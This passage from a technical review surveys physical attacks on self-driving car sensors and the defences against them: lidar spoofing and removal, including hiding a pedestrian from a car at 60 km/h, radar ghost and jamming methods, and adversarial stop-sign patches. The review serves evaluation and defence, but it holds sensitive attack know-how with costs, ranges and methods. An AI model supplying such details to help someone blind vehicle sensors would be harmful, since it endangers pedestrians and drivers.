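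The VLP-16 was also the only one of the seven lidars in the injection measurements on which the attackers could produce a pattern of their choice. Its successor, the VLP-32c, fires two lasers at once, and the attacker's beam is wide enough to reach both receivers, so false points always come in pairs at the same distance. The newer lidars registered false points only at unpredictable distances, with more than 19,000 on the Livox Horizon, 113 on the Hesai XT32 and 28 on the Ouster OS1-32. The Ouster's low figure is weak evidence about its defences, because the attackers had no laser that matched its unusual wavelength.

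The sample leaves out several kinds of lidar that matter on the road. Sato and colleagues could not buy the lidars Waymo builds for its own taxis, and did not test any that operate at 1,550 nanometres.

### What timing randomisation and fingerprinting stop

Two features account for most of the difference between old and new lidars. Manufacturers added both to prevent crosstalk between lidars in ordinary traffic, not for security.

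Timing randomisation varies the interval between pulses, so an attacker can no longer predict the next pulse and each false point misses its intended distance by a random amount. The standard deviation of this error ranged from 1.5 m for the Robosense Helios to 110 m for the Leddar Pixell. Sato and colleagues applied these errors to a simulated ghost car and tested five detectors on it. Randomisation reduced the rate at which they detected the ghost from 80% to 100% of cases to averages of between 16% and 34% for the five detectors.

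Randomising the pulse timing has less effect on high-frequency removal, because that attack does not depend on predicting the pulse. The Livox Horizon randomises its timing but still lost about 80% of its points in the attacked sector. A relay should in principle also work, since it responds to each pulse after the lidar has sent it.

Pulse fingerprinting marks a lidar's pulses so that it can recognize their returns. The XT32 appears to send two pulses per measurement, separated by a varying interval, and to reject returns with the wrong interval. Random attack pulses match the interval by chance in about 100 measurements per scan, which can be enough to create a ghost object. When Sato and colleagues reduced a simulated ghost car to 100 correctly placed points, the detectors detected it only 3% less often on average.

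Fingerprinting works much better against removal, because an attack that displaces only 100 points leaves most of a real car in place. Sato and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The simulated car approached a stationary car at 40 km/h. With the Helios, which has no fingerprinting, the simulated car crashed in all ten runs whenever the attack began at least 17 m away. With the XT32, it never crashed, even when the attack began at 20 m.

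A more complex fingerprint would be harder to match by chance, but it requires more pulses per measurement. Eye-safety rules limit the total laser power, so each of N pulses can have only 1/N of it, and the lidar's range falls roughly as 1/√N. Using four pulses instead of one would halve the range. Timing randomisation does not reduce the range, and Sato and colleagues recommend it for all future lidars.

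### Hiding a pedestrian from a car at 60 km/h

Until 2025, researchers had demonstrated lidar attacks from at most 15 m, against vehicles moving at no more than 5 km/h relative to the attacker. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, then tested attacks on a car moving at up to 60 km/h. A person drove the car, which had a lidar on its roof, along a straight, flat private road. The attack equipment stood at the roadside, and an automatic system kept its laser on the approaching lidar from 110 m away. A pedestrian stood 10 m from the equipment and 2 m outside the driving lane.

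The first series of tests used high-frequency removal against a Livox Horizon, which has timing randomisation but no fingerprinting. At 60 km/h, the manufacturer's detector missed the pedestrian in every frame from 70 m down to 30 m, and in 96% of frames between 30 and 20 m. Without the attack, it detected the pedestrian in 50% to 100% of frames, depending on distance, and in every frame between 40 and 10 m. The braking distance at this speed is 20 m, and a reaction time of half a second adds 8 m, so an automated car would need to detect the pedestrian at about 28 m, where the attack almost always succeeded.

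The 96% success rate is based on only about 24 frames, because the car covers 10 m in 0.6 seconds and the lidar scanned ten times per second over four runs. A single detection would bring the rate down to 96%. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because success between 30 and 20 m was at least 96% at all six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h.

Sato and colleagues also developed an adaptive version of the attack for lidars with fingerprinting. The attacker's laser fires only while the lidar is scanning towards the target, so it can cool between bursts and send denser pulses, which match the fingerprint more often. The attacker must know roughly when the lidar scans each direction, but doesn't need to predict individual pulses. Sato and colleagues call this grey-box knowledge.

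In tests with stationary equipment, the adaptive attack removed 96% of the points in a 20-degree sector from the XT32 and all of them from the Hesai AT128, another fingerprinted lidar. Ordinary high-frequency removal erased at most about 20% from either. The ordinary attack was enough against a third fingerprinted lidar, the Livox Mid-360. A data sheet that lists fingerprinting is therefore weak evidence of protection unless someone has tested that model.

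The adaptive attack was less reliable on the moving car. The table gives the results for the AT128 at 60 km/h, along with the share of frames in which the detector missed the pedestrian even without the attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Missed under attack | Missed without attack |
|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 50% | 51% |

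Between 20 and 30 m, the attack made no measurable difference. Sato and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to scans in which their equipment failed to pick up the lidar's light, and they expect better equipment could correct this. The detector itself also performed poorly, missing a plainly visible pedestrian in half of the frames at the distance where the car would have to brake.

The purpose-built equipment cost about $2,300, excluding laboratory instruments and a laptop worth roughly $11,400. A small, skilled group could therefore carry out the attack, although the tests depended on a flat road and on knowing the lidar's height in advance.

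### The slower test with automated driving

A human drove in all the 60 km/h tests, so they measured what the lidar and detector missed but not how an automated car would respond. To test the response, Sato and colleagues used a small development vehicle with a VLP-32c lidar, controlled by the open-source driving software Autoware. Its lidar detector simply groups neighbouring points into objects. The vehicle drove towards an inflatable car at 5 km/h. It stopped 7 m away when there was no attack, but drove into the inflatable car under high-frequency removal.

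At 5 km/h, the vehicle needs less than a metre to stop, even with a half-second reaction time. It could have stopped even if detection had come shortly before impact, so the collision suggests a sustained failure of detection. In a second test, synchronised injection placed a ghost wall in the vehicle's path as it drove at 15 km/h. The vehicle stopped before the wall and stayed there for as long as the attack continued.

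Together, the fast and slow tests make a high-speed crash plausible for a car that relies on one vulnerable lidar. Neither test demonstrates such a crash, and a commercial robotaxi has more sensors and may have defences. The Autoware vehicle also used an older lidar with a predictable scan. Before publishing their results, Sato and colleagues warned companies that operate Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles with lidar.

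### Detectors that resist removal are easier to fool with ghosts

The same false points can affect detectors quite differently. In the study of nine lidars, Sato and colleagues tested three types of detector. One divides space into small cells, another works directly on the points, and a third combines the two methods. They also trained one cell-based detector, PointPillars, on five different datasets. When they simulated a ghost car with randomised timing, the version trained on nuScenes detected it every time, while the version trained on Waymo's data detected it in 16% of cases on average and the Apollo version in 10%.

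The version trained on nuScenes could detect a car from as few as ten points. This made it easy to inject a fake car, but hard to hide a real one, because a few surviving points were enough to reveal it. The versions trained on Waymo's and Apollo's data resisted injection better but removal worse. A low injection rate is therefore evidence of general robustness only if the same detector also does well against removal.

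*ATLAS* (June 2026) finds the same trade-off between the two kinds of attack in newer detectors. Zhang and colleagues simulated attacks using Waymo's public driving data and ran nine detectors on the resulting 460,000-plus scans, which alternate between clean and attacked stretches. For injection, they took between 100 and 1,000 points from a recorded car and placed them 15 to 20 m ahead. For removal, they deleted points in a sector around a real vehicle. Each attack lasted 32 frames, or about three seconds.

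| Detector | Scans used | Normal score (mAP) | Ghosts accepted | Vehicles hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

The ghosts in this table had 500 to 1,000 points and stayed fixed to the road, and the removal sector was 60 degrees wide. The better detectors lost fewer real vehicles but accepted more ghosts. Raising the confidence threshold would not filter out all the ghosts, because in most settings at least a fifth of those accepted scored above 0.7. The simulated removal was most complete with a 20-degree sector, and every detector then lost 94% to 100% of the vehicles.

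Using several scans gave the detectors little protection when an attack began, because they gave the current scan the most weight. The same weighting let them recover quickly afterward. In one removal test, a detector that uses four scans missed about 47% of vehicles as soon as the current scan was attacked, and about 90% once all four were affected. When the current scan was clean again, the detector missed about 15%, even though the three older scans were still corrupted.

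Zhang and colleagues suspect that detectors accept ghosts because of a common training method, in which developers paste cars recorded in one scene into another to give the detector more examples. Pasting may not account for which objects should block the lidar's view of others, so a detector can learn to accept cars that could not physically appear that way. Their evidence is indirect. When they added a memory component to one detector, it missed fewer hidden vehicles but accepted more ghosts in five of six settings. Training the same detector with and without pasted cars would test the explanation more directly.

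These percentages measure success in simulation, not on the road. *ATLAS* counts removal only in frames where the simulated attack fired, and treats a vehicle as hidden if the detector's box overlaps the true one by less than 70%. A car that the detector finds but misplaces can therefore count as hidden. The removal rates match those measured on the AT128, which lost 90% of its points across a 60-degree sector, while the XT32 lost only 38%. The ghosts have the detailed shape of a real car, which attackers could reproduce on only one old lidar in the hardware tests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to check their ranking of detectors against physical attacks.

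### Mirrors, radio interference and rain

An attacker can fool a lidar without a laser. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used ordinary flat mirrors to redirect the lidar's own pulses. If a mirror deflects a pulse towards the sky, no echo returns, and an object behind the mirror disappears from the point cloud. If the pulse hits another object and returns by way of the mirror, the lidar reports a point behind the mirror. With the mirror 15 m from the lidar and the object 5 m from the mirror, the false point appears 20 m from the lidar, in the direction of the mirror.

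A mirror's ghost consists of genuine echoes of the lidar's own light, so neither timing randomisation nor fingerprinting can reject it. As with a relay, the ghost can't appear nearer than the attacker's device. It can still move threateningly, because a car driving straight at a mirror closes on its own reflection at twice its driving speed. Yahia and colleagues tested mirrors outdoors and on a vehicle driven by Autoware, where the false points led to unsafe decisions such as emergency braking. The mirrors cost about $60. Shop windows and polished vehicles can cause the same errors by accident, so a test for this attack also covers that hazard.

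Electromagnetic interference enters through the lidar's electronics rather than its optics. Zhang and colleagues cite PhantomLiDAR, an attack of this kind that injected 16,000 points. An optical filter would not block this interference, so a defence would need to shield the electronics or check the signals inside them. The threat depends on where the points appear as well as how many there are, because a convincing ghost object requires control over their positions.

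Rain can weaken a genuine echo more than an attacker's light, because the lidar's light has to travel to the object and back while the attacker's travels only one way. Suppose rain reduces visibility to 300 m, which corresponds to an extinction coefficient of about 0.01 per metre. Light from an attacker 60 m away keeps 55% of its strength, while the echo from a pedestrian at 50 m keeps 37%, so the attacker's advantage over the echo grows by a factor of 1.5. But rain also weakens and scatters the lidar light that an attacker needs for aiming or synchronisation. Sato and colleagues varied the speed in their road tests but not the weather, so their results don't show which effect is stronger.

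### Attacks on the car's estimate of its own position

Many automated vehicles find their position by matching the lidar scan to a stored map. On a street between two long, plain walls, the walls fix the car's sideways position, but only features such as poles, doorways and side streets show how far along the street the car is. An attacker who removes or displaces those features can make the scan fit the map equally well several metres away. An error of 3.5 m is about the width of a lane. The detector may still find every nearby vehicle correctly while the system looks for lanes, stop lines and traffic lights in the wrong places.

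SLAMSpoof and its successor D-SLAMSpoof are attacks of this kind, named after simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM). An inertial defence uses accelerometers and gyroscopes, which measure the car's motion without any outside signal. If the lidar position jumps by 2 m in a tenth of a second while the accelerometers show steady driving, the system can reject the lidar position.

The inertial estimate is reliable only for a short time because its errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² produces a position error of about 0.2 m after three seconds and 2.5 m after ten. The estimate should be accurate enough for the vehicle to slow down or stop, but not to continue a long journey. An attack that shifts the position slowly enough could also pass for normal sensor drift.

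### Recovering hidden objects from the full waveform

During a high-frequency removal attack, the genuine echo still reaches the lidar, but the strongest peak in the light it receives is usually an attack pulse. The lidar records the full waveform, which is how the light level changes throughout each measurement, but normally keeps only the strongest peak. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) presents PULSAR-Net, a system that uses the rest of the waveform to find the genuine echo.

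The system also relies on many modern lidars measuring in several directions at once, which gives a separate waveform for each direction. The attacker's beam is wider than the lidar, so the same false pulses appear at the same moments in all of these waveforms. Genuine echoes arrive at different times if the lidar's beams hit objects at different distances. For example, a car at 20 m produces a peak after 133 nanoseconds in some waveforms and a wall at 40 m produces one after 267 nanoseconds in others, while a false pulse may appear in all of them after 300 nanoseconds.

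The obvious method is to average the simultaneous waveforms and subtract the average from each. In simulated attacks, this recovered at most 46% of the points, because it left some false pulses and weakened the genuine peaks. PULSAR-Net instead uses a neural network to label each part of a waveform as background, echo or attack. It then masks the attack pulses and takes the strongest remaining peak. With at least four simultaneous beams, it placed 83% to 90% of the points within half a metre of their true distance.

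PULSAR-Net needs simultaneous measurements of multiple beams to recover data that a detector can use. With only one beam measured at a time, it still recovered 68% of the points on simulated nuScenes data, but the PointPillars detector scored 0.9 mAP on the result, compared with 69.9 without an attack.

Yoshida and colleagues then tested the system with a lidar they had developed with a manufacturer, which measures in 96 directions at once and outputs the full waveform. They attacked the lidar with high-frequency removal and labelled 3,106 vehicles 3 to 59 m away. Without the defence, detection almost completely failed. PULSAR-Net made 92% of the hidden vehicles detectable again in static scenes and 73% in driving scenes at up to 30.5 km/h. These results on real hardware are encouraging because they had trained PULSAR-Net only on simulated attacks.

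The driving figure is harder to interpret because Yoshida and colleagues had no recordings of the same drives without jamming, so some of the missing 27% may be vehicles that the detector would have overlooked anyway. They also did not analyse how often the reconstruction creates ghost objects during driving. The labelled objects were vehicles, so the tests do not show whether the system can recover a pedestrian like the one hidden in the 60 km/h tests. The physical tests did not include the adaptive attack, although the simulated training data contained dense, irregular pulses meant to be harder to remove.

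A car using PULSAR-Net would need considerable computing power and a lidar that provides full waveforms and measures in several directions at once. PULSAR-Net processed about 32 scans per second on a high-end graphics card. Yoshida and colleagues intend it to run only after a separate check has detected jamming, and they still expect the car to slow down or move to a safe place. The reconstruction would give the car some view of the road while it does so.

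### Demonstrated lidar attacks

| Attack | Effect | Knowledge needed | Range shown | Sensors affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | Ghost no nearer than the attacker's equipment | No scanning pattern | 1 m | In principle also lidars with randomised timing |
| Synchronised injection | Ghost at a chosen distance | Scanning pattern and current position in it | 10 m for chosen patterns; a cruder ghost wall up to 60 m ahead of a car at 60 km/h | Chosen patterns on the VLP-16 only; cruder ghosts on the VLP-32c |
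| Synchronised removal | Real object's points moved into the discarded zone | Scanning pattern and current position in it | 10 m, at up to 5 km/h | Older lidars with predictable timing |
| High-frequency removal | Real object dissolved into random points | None about the scanning pattern | Aimed from 110 m at a car travelling at 60 km/h | Old and new lidars, including the fingerprinted Mid-360; XT32 and AT128 largely resist |
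| Adaptive high-frequency removal | The same, despite fingerprinting | Rough timing of the scan | Pedestrian hidden at 30 to 70 m from a car at 60 km/h | AT128 when moving; XT32 and AT128 when stationary |
| Mirrors | Ghost or hidden object | General knowledge of the road and the lidar's mounting position | Outdoor tests, including a vehicle driven by Autoware | Ouster OS1-128; in principle any lidar that uses reflected pulses |

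## Establishing what an attacker can do to radar

Unlike a lidar, a radar rejects most signals that don't match its own transmission. The receiver mixes each incoming signal with the chirp the radar is transmitting and keeps only frequency differences of up to 10 or 20 MHz, as Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023) explain in *MadRadar*. A false echo therefore has to sweep through the same frequencies at the same rate and at almost the same time. With a chirp slope of 30 MHz per microsecond and a 15 MHz filter, the false chirp must arrive no more than half a microsecond after the real one starts.

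Within that window, the frequency difference sets the ghost's range. By the earlier formula, d = cf/(2S), a 1 MHz error in the beat frequency moves the ghost by 5 m at this slope. Timing errors also move it, since a false chirp that arrives 20 nanoseconds late is 0.6 MHz off and makes the ghost appear 3 m too far away. If the slope is slightly wrong, the frequency difference drifts during the chirp and the ghost smears. A slope error of 0.01 MHz per microsecond adds up to 0.4 MHz over a 40-microsecond chirp, or 2 m of smear.

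Faking speed requires much finer control than faking range. The radar measures speed from the change in phase between chirps. With 40-microsecond chirps and a 4 mm wavelength, an approach at 10 m/s changes the phase by 72 degrees per chirp, so an attacker faking that speed has to reproduce that change. But a mismatch of only 5 kHz between the attacker's and victim's carrier frequencies, about one part in 15 million, also produces 72 degrees per chirp, while changing the range by just 2.5 cm. *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks* (Graff and Humphreys, 2023) simulated the problem and found it difficult at millimetre wavelengths because of severe Doppler shifts and fast sweeps, especially for an attacker with off-the-shelf equipment.

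### Checking range against speed

Because the radar measures range and speed separately, its software can compare them. Suppose an object's range falls from 40 m to 39 m in 0.1 seconds while its Doppler reading shows an approach at 2 m/s. The change in range implies 10 m/s, so the two measurements disagree by 8 m/s. If each range has a standard error of 10 cm, the speed calculated from two of them has a standard error of 1.4 m/s, so range error is unlikely to explain a gap more than five times as large. Doppler ambiguity can't explain it either, because this radar's speed readings repeat only every 50 m/s.

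A pedestrian crossing the road passes the check, since both measurements cover only motion along the line of sight. A real truck could fail it for a moment if the strongest echo jumps from the rear bumper to the cab. The software should therefore compare several frames before rejecting an object.

Early attacks would have failed a check that an object's measured speed matches its change in distance. In *Who is in Control?* (2020), roadside attackers who knew the radar's waveform spoofed an automated test car. In *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, Komissarov and Wool point out that those attackers faked speed only by changing the false object's distance between measurements. Their own attack controlled the false signal's delay and phase together. It showed a car 60 m ahead braking at 10 m/s² and reaching the victim's car about 3.5 seconds later, with distance and speed in agreement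 throughout. They ran this attack and another that faked acceleration 15 times each.

That result shows the attack can work in principle, but it is weak evidence that it would work on a road. The attacker knew all the chirp settings, and both radars were software-defined radios (general-purpose radios whose signals a computer generates) operating at 1 GHz instead of the 76 to 81 GHz of modern car radars. The radars were connected by 15 m cables, with an added delay to simulate a distance of 60 m.

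*Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) claims the first truly wireless attack on automotive-grade radars at 76 to 78 GHz, creating several moving ghost objects at chosen angles and noise that hides real objects. Vennam and colleagues, who developed the attack described next, list it among attacks that needed knowledge of the radar's settings and a wired link for synchronization. Both descriptions can be true if the false echo travelled through the air while the timing signal travelled through a cable, which a roadside attacker would not have.

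### Reflecting the radar's own chirp

In *mmSpoof*, Vennam, Jain and colleagues (2023) avoided synchronization by using the victim's own signal. Their device receives the chirp, shifts its frequency, amplifies it and sends it back. Raising the frequency makes the ghost appear nearer than the device, which a lidar relay cannot do. A very small additional shift changes the ghost's apparent speed with almost no effect on range, so the attacker can set both and keep them consistent. The device also adjusts its amplification, because a ghost at 5 m should return a stronger echo than one at 25 m.

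The attacker doesn't need to know the radar's chirp settings in advance, because the device measures them. Stationary tests covered 30 to 100 m. In tests with a radar on a moving car, the device added about 30 m to the measured distance and 2 m/s to the speed, with median errors of 1.8% and 2.7%. The plotted speeds were only a few metres per second. The team attacked a commercial 24 GHz radar platform that it had configured for the tests, not a production car's sensor.

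### Removing and moving objects

Hunt and colleagues' MadRadar transmits its own chirps and needs no advance knowledge of the victim radar's chirp settings or timing. It observes about six frames of the victim's signal, estimates the chirp settings and predicts when the next frame will start. It can then add a ghost object, remove a real one, or do both so that the real object appears to move.

An attacker can remove an object from a radar's output by exploiting the way many radars separate objects from noise. The software averages the power in neighbouring range and speed cells and reports an object only where the echo exceeds a multiple of that average. Suppose the multiple is ten and a car's echo is 20 times the normal noise. If the attacker triples the power in the neighbouring cells, the threshold rises to 30 times the normal noise, while the power in the car's cell rises to only about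 22 times. The car disappears from the output although its echo is as strong as before. Most filters for ordinary radar interference would miss the attack, because the false signal resembles a normal echo before the radar processes it for range and speed.

In simulations with the attacker 75 m away, detection fell steeply for vehicles more than about 25 m from the victim. Nearer vehicles returned echoes stronger than the attack signal. With a half-second reaction time and braking at 5 m/s², a car travelling at about 13 m/s (48 km/h) can stop within 25 m. At higher speeds, the hidden vehicle would reappear too late for the car to stop before reaching it.

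In the simulations, 90% of the successful ghosts were also within 1.3 m of their intended positions. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) credits MadRadar with high precision achieved through software-defined radio, but those errors of about a metre are simulated. The physical prototype operated at 1.5 GHz against another software-defined radio, and 90% of its trials were within 9.7 m and 1.8 m/s of the intended range and speed. Its range errors were slightly smaller than a simulation of the same equipment had predicted, which gives the full-scale simulation some support. Its speed errors were larger than predicted, which Hunt and colleagues attribute to phase noise in the radios.

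In an outdoor test, a car driving away at 9 m/s vanished from the radar's output at about 50 m as soon as the attack began. In another, the attacker's car drove at 13 m/s and the victim's at 4.5 m/s, and the radar showed the attacker's car approaching when it was pulling away. Attacking real car radars would need a transmitter costing tens of thousands of dollars and an expensive signal-processing board.

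| Attack | Effect | Knowledge needed | Distance and speed tested | Victim radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronized chirps, 2021 | False braking or acceleration of the car ahead | All chirp settings | 60 m simulated over cable, no motion | Software-defined radio at 1 GHz |
| mmSpoof, 2023 | Ghost at a chosen range and speed | None in advance | 30 to 100 m, car at a few m/s | Commercial platform at 24 GHz |
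| MadRadar, 2023 | Ghost, removal or false movement | No radar settings, but the positions and speeds of the vehicles | Removal at about 50 m, attacker's car at 13 m/s | Software-defined radio at 1.5 GHz |

### Jamming

An attacker can jam a radar knowing little more than its frequency band, but wastes most of the jamming power. The example radar sweeps through 1.2 GHz, and its 15 MHz filter admits only about 1% of noise spread over that band. The attacker recovers some of this loss because the jamming signal travels only one way, so it weakens with the square of the distance, while the radar's echo weakens with the fourth power.

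Xu and colleagues cite existing methods for defeating radar jamming, and Vennam and colleagues note that a blinded radar is obviously malfunctioning. But a car that detects the jamming still needs a fallback.

### Materials that absorb or redirect the signal

A passive attack needs no transmitter. If a covering absorbs or deflects 99% of the energy an object would return, the object's detection range falls to 32% of its normal value under the fourth-power law. A radar that could detect the object at 150 m would then detect it at 47 m, slightly less than the 50 m that the car in the earlier example needs to stop from 20 m/s. Three metal plates that meet at right angles have the opposite effect because they send radio waves straight back. Small boats carry such reflectors so that ships' radars can detect them, and a hand-sized one can return about as much energy as a car.

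*MetaWave* (2023) uses cheap tags made from commercially available materials to hide objects or create ghosts. Hunt and colleagues point out that such a tag cannot move its ghost during the attack, and that the attacker must design it for a particular radar configuration and place. *mmVanish*, a short follow-up, extends the vanishing attack to several radars, so adding a second radar with different settings may be a weaker defence than it seems.

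In *TileMask*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2023) used cheap, easily concealed shaped objects to attack the neural networks that detect objects in radar data. The attack depends on the model as well as the echo, so success against one detector is weak evidence about another. The survey *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026) lists a 2025 attack on models that classify radar point clouds. *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (2026) covers surfaces engineered to control how they reflect radio waves, but for wireless sensing in general.

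### Varying the chirp

Random changes to the chirp make a synchronized attack less precise. In a test by Hunt and colleagues, the victim shifted the start of each frame by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 microsecond. An unpredicted shift of that size misplaces the ghost by 150 m. The defence prevented an accurate ghost, but MadRadar detected the randomization and switched to jamming across about 1,000 m of range and 200 m/s of speed, which still hid the target. Randomization therefore protects better against ghosts than against removal, as it does for lidar. It also led the attacker to use broad interference, which should be easier to notice than a few false cells around one car.

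Randomizing the chirp's start time does little against a device that reflects whatever chirp arrives, but changing the slope can work. Suppose the device is 40 m away and shifts the frequency by 4 MHz. At a slope of 30 MHz per microsecond, the ghost appears 20 m closer than the device. If the radar raises the slope to 40 MHz per microsecond, the same shift moves the ghost only 15 m, so it jumps from 20 m to 25 m while real objects stay where they are. The radar has to change the slope faster than the attacker can measure it, and Vennam and colleagues expect this to complicate the radar's signal processing considerably.

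Komissarov and Wool note that random phases and frequency hopping also need extra circuitry, and that random phases add errors to an already noisy speed measurement. In 2021, the evidence for the frequency-hopping designs they cited came only from simulation. Hopping would also reduce ordinary interference between cars, so manufacturers have a reason besides security to pay for it. In 2023, Hunt and colleagues reported that no commercial millimetre-wave radar varied its chirp settings from frame to frame.

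Pausing transmission is a simpler test, since an echo that continues while the radar is silent must be false. The pauses take up measurement time, and the test misses a device that reflects the radar's own signal, because the reflections stop when transmission does.

### Angle and imaging radar

A ghost from a single device normally appears in the device's direction, whatever the ghost's range. Suppose a roadside device is 30 m ahead and 4 m to the side, and places a stationary ghost at a range of 15 m. After the car has driven 10 m, a real object at the ghost's original position would be 22 degrees off-axis, but the ghost appears at 11 degrees, in line with the device. Tracking software can detect this mismatch. The check fails when the attacker drives directly ahead in the same lane, because a real car there would appear in the same direction as the ghost. If the 2022 claim of ghosts at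 chosen angles holds without a wired link, the check would also be weaker against roadside attackers.

Imaging radar, also called 4D radar because it measures height as well as range, speed and horizontal angle, allows a stricter test. A car 1.8 m wide spans 3.4 degrees at 30 m, so the 12-channel radar described earlier, with a resolution of 9.5 degrees, cannot distinguish it from a point. A radar with a resolution of one degree, which takes about 115 channels, can separate the car's echoes into three or four directions, while a ghost produced by a single device comes from only one. At 100 m the car also spans only about one degree, so the test loses most of its value.

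Vennam and colleagues accept that their attack could not create controllable ghosts against imaging radar combined with advanced perception software, though they expect it to degrade the system's performance. They argued for this view but did not test it. Jamming and absorbing materials do not need a convincingly shaped ghost, so finer resolution is a less direct defence against them.

### Is radar the hardest sensor to deceive?

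People often claim that radar is harder to attack than other sensors. The comparison with cameras has some support. In their 2022 survey, Xu and colleagues put the cost of stickers used against cameras at under $100 and that of radar spoofers at over $1,000. But they put laser spoofers for lidar in the same cost and size class as radar spoofers. Radar measures speed independently, which gives it a check that pulsed lidar lacks. However, creating a convincing false object in lidar data can take hundreds or thousands of spoofed points, while one well-placed echo may be enough to fool a radar with poor angular resolution.

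The published attacks on lidar are more complete than those on radar, since they include hiding a pedestrian from commercial sensors at 60 km/h. The radar tests used slower vehicles, other frequencies or cables. Radar could be harder to attack, but fewer researchers may have tried, and Hunt and colleagues note that the security of car radars had only recently begun to attract attention. Testing an attack on a production radar at 76 to 81 GHz and normal road speed, without a cable or prior knowledge of its settings, would give much better evidence. Until such tests exist, the claim that radar is harder to attack is too weak a reason to let it overrule the other sensors.

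Comparing radar with other sensors doesn't solve the problem either. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses attacks on systems that combine the two sensors. Komissarov and Wool point out that radar may be the only reliable sensor left in bad weather, so a false radar reading in dense fog could go undetected.

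## Establishing what an attacker can do to cameras and the models that read them

An attacker can mislead a camera-based system without sending its sensor a false signal. A sticker on a stop sign reflects ordinary light, the camera records it correctly, and the error arises in the neural network that interprets the image. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input or an object, chosen to make a learned model err. A patch, such as a sticker, is a perturbation confined to a limited area. Patches cost little, but many fail because a moving camera sees them from a different position in every frame.

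### Optimising a patch over distance, angle and light

With the 2,000-pixel focal length used earlier, a stop sign 75 cm wide spans 30 pixels at 50 m and 150 pixels at 10 m. A 10 cm sticker on it spans 4 pixels and 20 pixels at those distances. Most of the fine detail that fools a network at 10 m is lost at 50 m, so a patch designed from a single photograph works from roughly one place.

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) proposed a remedy called expectation over transformation. The attacker searches for the altered object x′ that maximises

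E_{t∼T}[log P(y | t(x′))], subject to E_{t∼T}[d(t(x′), t(x))] ≤ ε.

Here x is the original object, x′ is the altered one, and T is a range of viewing conditions, each with a probability. One draw t from T might be a view from 20 m away, 15 degrees to the side and in shade, and t(x′) is the image of the altered object under those conditions. P(y | t(x′)) is the probability that the network assigns to y, the wrong label the attacker wants, and E is the average over many draws. The distance d measures the difference between the altered and original objects as the camera would see them, and ε caps its average to limit how conspicuous the change is. For a sticker, the attacker also restricts the change to part of the surface.

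Because of the logarithm, a pattern that works moderately well everywhere scores higher than one that works almost perfectly in one place but fails elsewhere. Suppose T contains only two distances, 10 m and 30 m. A pattern that gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 at 10 m and 0.01 at 30 m has an average logarithm of −2.3. Another that gives it 0.6 at both distances averages −0.5, so the method selects the second pattern.

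Evaluating every possible view is impossible, so the method samples a few at random in each round. It calculates how a small change in the pattern would alter the network's output for each view, then averages the results to decide how to adjust the pattern. To hide a sign instead of relabelling it, the attacker adjusts the pattern to lower the detector's confidence that a sign is there.

The calculation requires the network's internal parameters, which makes this a white-box attack. An attacker without them can optimise the patch on a public model, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target. The patch may also fail under conditions missing from T, such as when a printer reproduces its colours badly.

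### The stop-sign dispute

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes the best-known case. Its method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), produced black and white stickers for a real stop sign. With the stickers on the sign, the targeted network gave the wrong label the attacker intended in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. In the laboratory, that label was a 45 mph speed limit, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

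Before these results, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) had found, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, that earlier physical attacks did not disrupt detection from a moving platform. They suspected that each pattern worked only over a small range of distances, and asked whether anyone could make one that worked under most viewing conditions. The stickers seemed to show that this was possible.

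The same group replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), for which the stickers' creators shared their data. The stickers had fooled a classifier, which only has to label an image of a sign. A car needs a detector, which searches the whole image for signs and places its own box around each one. A slightly different box shifts and rescales the pattern, which may disrupt it. Two months later, Lu, Sibai and Fabry themselves fooled two standard detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), but they needed large perturbations.

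The objection about viewpoint was therefore correct for early attacks, but the limit it described was not permanent. It still partly applies. In later outdoor tests where the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, a version of RP2 hid a stop sign in every frame taken from 25 to 30 m away, but in only 10% of frames taken from 5 to 10 m away.

### Thirty attacks on commercial cars

Most of this research used academic models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first success against a commercial system, with altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled one car in real driving. Testing one car could not show whether other manufacturers' systems had the same weakness.

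*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025, tested four recent cars from brands that sell well in the US. Wang and colleagues did not disclose which cars but listed five candidates, including the Tesla Model 3 and Toyota Camry. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both. Wang and colleagues chose three published methods for hiding signs, including RP2, and optimised each on two surrogate detectors. With five sign functions across the four cars, this made 30 combinations.

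The researchers drove each car past each patched sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. The attack failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations of car and patched sign. In the other two combinations, the patch hid the stop sign in all three runs. Both involved the same car, the one that recognised both stop signs and speed-limit signs. That car still recognised the patched speed-limit signs.

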